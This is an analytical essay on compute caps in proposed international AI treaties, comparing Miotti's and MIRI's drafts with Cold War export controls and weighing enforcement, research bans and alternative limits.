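A buyer can get around an export limit on computer speed by running a slower machine for longer. The State Department pointed out that most weapons design work could be done on uncontrolled computers with only somewhat more time. A limit on training compute counts total operations, so running slower chips for longer doesn't help a developer stay below it.

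Clustering matters less for the same reason. An ordinary computer at the current limit of 70 WT performs up to 233 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and would need about 1,360 years to perform 10^25. A thousand of them would need sixteen months. Under the Wassenaar level, each of the thousand is a separate legal machine. A training threshold adds up all their operations, provided that somebody knows the machines are working on the same model. (Limits on chip clusters, which some draft AI treaties include, would again depend on how inspectors define a single cluster.)

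APP would also be a poor unit for AI. It counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which suits physical simulations, but developers train most AI models with shorter numbers. An AI chip with a modest APP rating could therefore still do a great deal of useful training.

Export controls are easier to enforce than a training cap in one respect, because they apply to a physical product that has to cross a border. Training can take place entirely inside one country, on chips the developer already owns. A treaty cap would also differ politically, because it would apply to the signatories' own companies, whereas the United States restricted other countries' computers while its own laboratories bought the fastest available. Those companies would have at least as much reason as the computer makers did to argue that foreign competitors were about to overtake them.

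Efficiency gains also push the two kinds of limit in opposite directions. Faster chips made any given speed more common, which gave officials a reason to raise the export level. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a limit based on danger may have to fall. Every change to the American licence level in the table was an increase. The closest thing to a reduction was the 1997 law, in which Congress required sellers to notify the government before any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, although civilian buyers there had been free to buy machines up to 7,000 since January 1996. In July 1999 the White House announced that it would raise the notification level to 6,500.

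## Compute caps in proposed treaties

The two main draft treaties to cap AI training both set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. They differ in how the parties could lower the limit as training methods improve, and in what else the parties would have to control to keep it effective.

### Two drafts with the same cap

In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti proposed a worldwide cap on training compute as one of three policies to reduce the risk of human extinction. The others were an international institution for research on advanced AI and a requirement that developers show their systems to be acceptably safe. Miotti put the cap into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which was revised in 2025.

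That treaty requires developers to follow safeguards, such as outside audits, for AI systems above 10^21 FLOP. It requires states to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, this ban covers existing models, so a company that had downloaded a large open-weight model would have to delete it. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second country ratifies it, even if neither country has an AI industry.

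The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty text acknowledges that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, and Miotti expects the thresholds to fall. An international agency would eventually adjust them, but the parties would still have to negotiate its creation, and the draft has no voting rule for changing a threshold in the meantime.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

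| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10^24 | Above 10^24 |
| Post-training ban | No separate limit | Above 10^23 |
| Oversight | Above 10^21 | Above 10^22 |
| Larger models that already exist | Illegal | Legal to run |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Who changes the number | Yearly conference, later an agency | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
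| General review | Every year | Every three years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months |

The post-training limit is aimed mainly at models that exist when the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, many with public weights. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could stop large modifications. However, the limit applies to each post-training run, and the draft does not make clear whether successive runs on one model count together toward it. The EU's one-third rule for modifications has a similar gap.

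For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors may refuse, so this is stricter than an ordinary trigger. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that runs in this range require only reports, which contradicts the article.

Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and every council member has a veto. At first the only members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the limits. But it also makes it harder to lower a threshold that has become too high, since either government could let an emergency reduction lapse.

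The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers now mostly train using numbers with fewer bits. Without a conversion rule, a developer could argue that most of its training doesn't count. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers does not lower the total.

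Counting errors would have more serious consequences under this treaty than under any existing threshold. Governments would presume that unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, and could respond with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. The two standard formulas for calculating training compute could put the same run on opposite sides of the cap. On-site approval should settle this for declared runs, but governments would argue over estimates for suspected secret runs, as they did over Soviet nuclear tests.

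### Why the drafters chose a number below the frontier

Nobody knows how much training compute a superintelligent system would need. Scaling laws can't be used to work this out, because they predict a model's error, not its abilities. MIRI's researchers accept that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and say the right decision is to brake hard.

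That is a good argument for a low threshold, but it doesn't single out 10^24, since a more cautious drafter could use it to justify 10^23. The choice seems to rest mostly on what existing models can do. DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the drafters did not consider models of that kind dangerous in the relevant sense. They were less comfortable with frontier models, because AI companies had begun to admit that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

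The drafters also expected the treaty to take effect one or two years after they wrote it, and wanted a margin for better algorithms. Their cap of 10^24 is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that margin lasts one year, and if they improve tenfold, it lasts less than six months. More than a year has passed since November 2025, and no government has opened talks on the draft. By the drafters' reasoning, negotiators starting today should probably begin with a lower cap.

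MIRI's researchers want a cap only to prevent unacceptably dangerous systems. Someone worried about job losses might instead want a cap that stops AI from improving at all. The researchers hope the danger lies some way above today's models, but they can't tell how far, so they recommend staying below the frontier. Their number is therefore a limit below which they believe training is safe.

### Sixteen chips for two years

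The draft sets its limit on unmonitored chips to match the cap. MIRI's figure that 16 H100s would need about 730 days to reach 10^24 operations follows from the hardware formula for training compute, rearranged to give the length of the run:

L = C / (n × H × U)

As before, n is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each and U the utilisation. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The drafters assume training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed to 1.98 × 10^15, and a utilisation of 50%:

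10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days

So the figure is correct on its assumptions. Other plausible assumptions give very different times.

| Days for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 | 20% utilisation | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-bit training | 1,827 | 913 | 731 | 609 |
| 16-bit training | 3,653 | 1,827 | 1,461 | 1,218 |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, and most alternative assumptions make the run longer. The main exception is training with 4-bit numbers on newer chips. The draft rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same rating. If 4-bit training became practical, the same legal amount of hardware could reach 10^24 in about a year.

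Anyone cheating would use more chips. The drafters think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the assumed speed, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 117 days, and 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days. At the 2025 price in the draft, 100 H100s would cost about $3 million. The effective limit on a secret run is therefore the largest cluster that inspectors would miss, which is probably well above 16 chips.

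### Freezing the methods

A compute threshold can become outdated as training methods improve, and this is harder to correct under a cap than under a trigger because nobody may train and test new models above the cap. The technical body in MIRI's draft can require tests of models below the cap to help revise the thresholds, but it would have to estimate from harmless models how close the next training method might come to producing a dangerous one.

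Drift also means that inspectors have to look for smaller amounts of hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. After four years of threefold progress a year, or two years of tenfold, many people could therefore use their own computers to run a job that once needed 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap can last only if governments also stop the progress that would undermine it. Their draft treaty restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, on AI that doesn't use machine learning, and on faster AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

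The draft treaty would also create a whitelist of approved techniques for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Inspectors would read the training code and reject any technique invented after the treaty took effect. If methods become g times more efficient each year, C operations after t years are worth C × g^t operations with the original methods. The whitelist is meant to hold g^t at 1, so that a legal run of 10^24 operations is always worth 10^24 operations with the methods that existed at the start. It might also close some of the gaps in the counting rules, because the draft's definition of a method includes ways of generating training data.

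Below 10^22, developers need no approval and nobody checks their code. A secret method would have to be 100 times as efficient as the approved ones before a run of that size could match a legal run at the cap. That would take just over four years if efficiency tripled each year, or two years if it rose tenfold each year, and presumably longer if the research ban worked even partly. A single large discovery could shorten that time and might come with little warning. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

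### How much compute past inventions needed

If inventing better methods took enormous amounts of compute, a cap might slow progress without restrictions on researchers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, tested this premise on 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

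The compute requirements were mostly modest. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, some because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

The transformer shows how little a compute limit might catch. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft. They ran on hardware with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. At the speed the drafters assume, 16 H100s could repeat them all in about 42 minutes. Some innovations need more hardware. ZeRO, a method of splitting a model's training across many chips, took almost no operations, but its inventors tested it on the equivalent of about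 50 H100s, so under the treaty they would have needed a monitored facility.

The number of operations has also risen, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of compute. Barnett calculates that, if this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Limits at those levels might then slow research noticeably. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use less compute, so the trend may reflect how much they had more than how much they needed.

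The data have gaps that could make the compute estimates too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successes. Barnett also counted only the first demonstration of each idea, though companies often use much more compute to check that it works in a large model. This omission is more serious given Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some inventions help mainly at scale, since a cap might let researchers develop an idea with little compute but keep them from learning how well it works. But the study also excludes post-training methods, which have generally taken less compute to develop.

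Barnett concludes that a compute cap alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That supports restricting research, but it also makes the restrictions harder to enforce, because the experiments inspectors would have to detect may need only a handful of chips.

### Objections to the cap

Some people think no government would agree to a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. A reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out that this is far below the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26, so officials might dismiss it as outside serious debate. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political reasons. A MIRI researcher agreed and replied that the post was meant to supply the missing safety analysis.

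The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the existing thresholds trigger supervision rather than a ban. The EU does not claim that every model below 10^25 FLOP is safe. Still, MIRI's cap would require much more of governments, since it would ban every new general-purpose model of the size that the EU currently allows under supervision.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often missing until a crisis or a surge of public support creates it. There has been some movement, with 20 countries issuing a joint statement at the UN in September calling for stronger oversight, according to the Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). But the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, and MIRI's treaty cannot work without US participation.

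Others worry that 10^24 is too high. Another reader thought it possible to build superintelligence with only 10^20 operations, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The reader argued that training runs this small would be almost impossible to police, so governments should make plans that don't depend on policing them. There is little evidence for a figure that low. But Scher and colleagues themselves note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible.

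A cap of 10^24 would therefore help only if superintelligence needs more compute than a small unmonitored run but no more than someone would otherwise have used, and nobody can say how likely that is. If superintelligence needs more than that, the cap blocks useful models and prevents no catastrophe. If a small unmonitored run is enough, the cap does little and protection depends almost entirely on the research ban.

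Research bans are the hardest part to verify because a new algorithm may exist only in a notebook, whereas a hidden data centre uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Any new technique found in a monitored training run would also be evidence of banned research.

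The drafters cite American nuclear secrecy law, which has restricted whole categories of information since 1946, and an international centre that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after 1994. These are useful precedents for managing a small profession. But nuclear secrecy was backed by controls on uranium and plutonium, and nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without being noticed.

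Headcounts will also be a worse guide as AI systems do more of the research. MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models because those of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The drafters warned that if governments did not act before that changed, a treaty would need controls on running models as well as on training them. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, which tentatively credited AI with most of a large speed-up, suggests that this has begun to change. A treaty based on the 2025 draft would probably now need those controls, which the drafters expected to be much more invasive.

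### Other quantities a treaty could limit

A treaty could use other measures besides training compute. The table shows how training compute and the main alternatives rate on the three features associated with lasting limits.

| Quantity | Stable link to danger | Clear counting | Easy revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak | Possible with detailed rules | Yes, if the treaty allows it |
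| A country's stock of chips | Weak | Good for declared chips only | Slow |
| Size of a chip cluster | Weak | Fair | Yes on paper, hard to enforce downwards |
| Spending on training | Very weak | Fair | Yes |
| Developer's revenue | Very weak | Good for companies | Yes |
| Capability tests | Strongest | Poor | Mixed |

**Chip stocks** are the easiest of these to inspect because chips have serial numbers and a narrow supply chain. Scher and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. They propose that governments update a register of covered chips every 90 days. But chip counts have much the same weakness as the missile launcher counts of 1972, because better methods let each chip do more. A register also doesn't show which chips train new models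 and which answer customers' questions. Revising a limit on chips is slow because owners have to move, surrender or destroy equipment.

A limit on cluster size supports a training cap well because it makes secretly training a large model impractical. The limit needs a definition of a cluster, which the old export controls on computers lacked. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on the same job. The first two conditions are fairly easy to check. The third closes the loophole of spreading chips across many buildings, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might need to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. The technical body could order that reduction overnight, but finding all the smaller clusters would take far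 longer.

**Spending** and **revenue** thresholds are familiar to regulators from the California law and the original New York one. Both help to spare small companies, but neither is a good measure of danger. Because chips get cheaper while algorithms improve, the capability allowed under a fixed spending limit would grow even faster than under a fixed compute limit. A company that owns its chips could also manipulate its reported spending by choosing how to spread their cost. Revenue would be nearly useless in a treaty between states that suspect each other of secret projects, since a government laboratory may have none.

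Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and the drafters would prefer them except that testers can't run them until a model has been trained. The results also depend on how hard the testers try, because a new way of prompting can make an old model perform much better. Experts could easily add new tests, but rival governments might struggle to agree on what counts as failing.

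Tests are more useful alongside a compute limit. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can request copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the training if the model's abilities look worrying. This catches some models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests. But the body uses a compute threshold to decide which runs to monitor, so a dangerous run below 10^22 FLOP would escape both the tests and the limit.

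### What governments and companies were proposing in late 2026

None of the official proposals for international AI rules seems to contain a compute number so far. Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report on the EU's renewed push for a global pact mentions no training threshold. Officials hoped the push would be easier after Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global governance with Congress but expected it to take time. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants safeguards soon, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

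Canada has proposed creating a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that a global safety board was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). He had discussed an international safety organisation with G7 counterparts in September (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Several European civil society groups and researchers have asked EU leaders to back the board. Its supporters have apparently not said whether it would set limits on compute, though it could be a suitable body to oversee them.

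Industry leaders have mostly proposed judging models or slowing their development directly. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The waiting period is a numerical limit on time rather than compute. It isn't clear whether Amodei would use training compute to decide which developers the rules cover.

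Even MIRI does not expect governments to begin with a cap. In the staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft, the United States and China first issue a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They then warn each other before major training runs above an agreed threshold, and only later negotiate a ban. If governments followed this plan, the first compute threshold they agreed on would trigger a warning rather than limit training.
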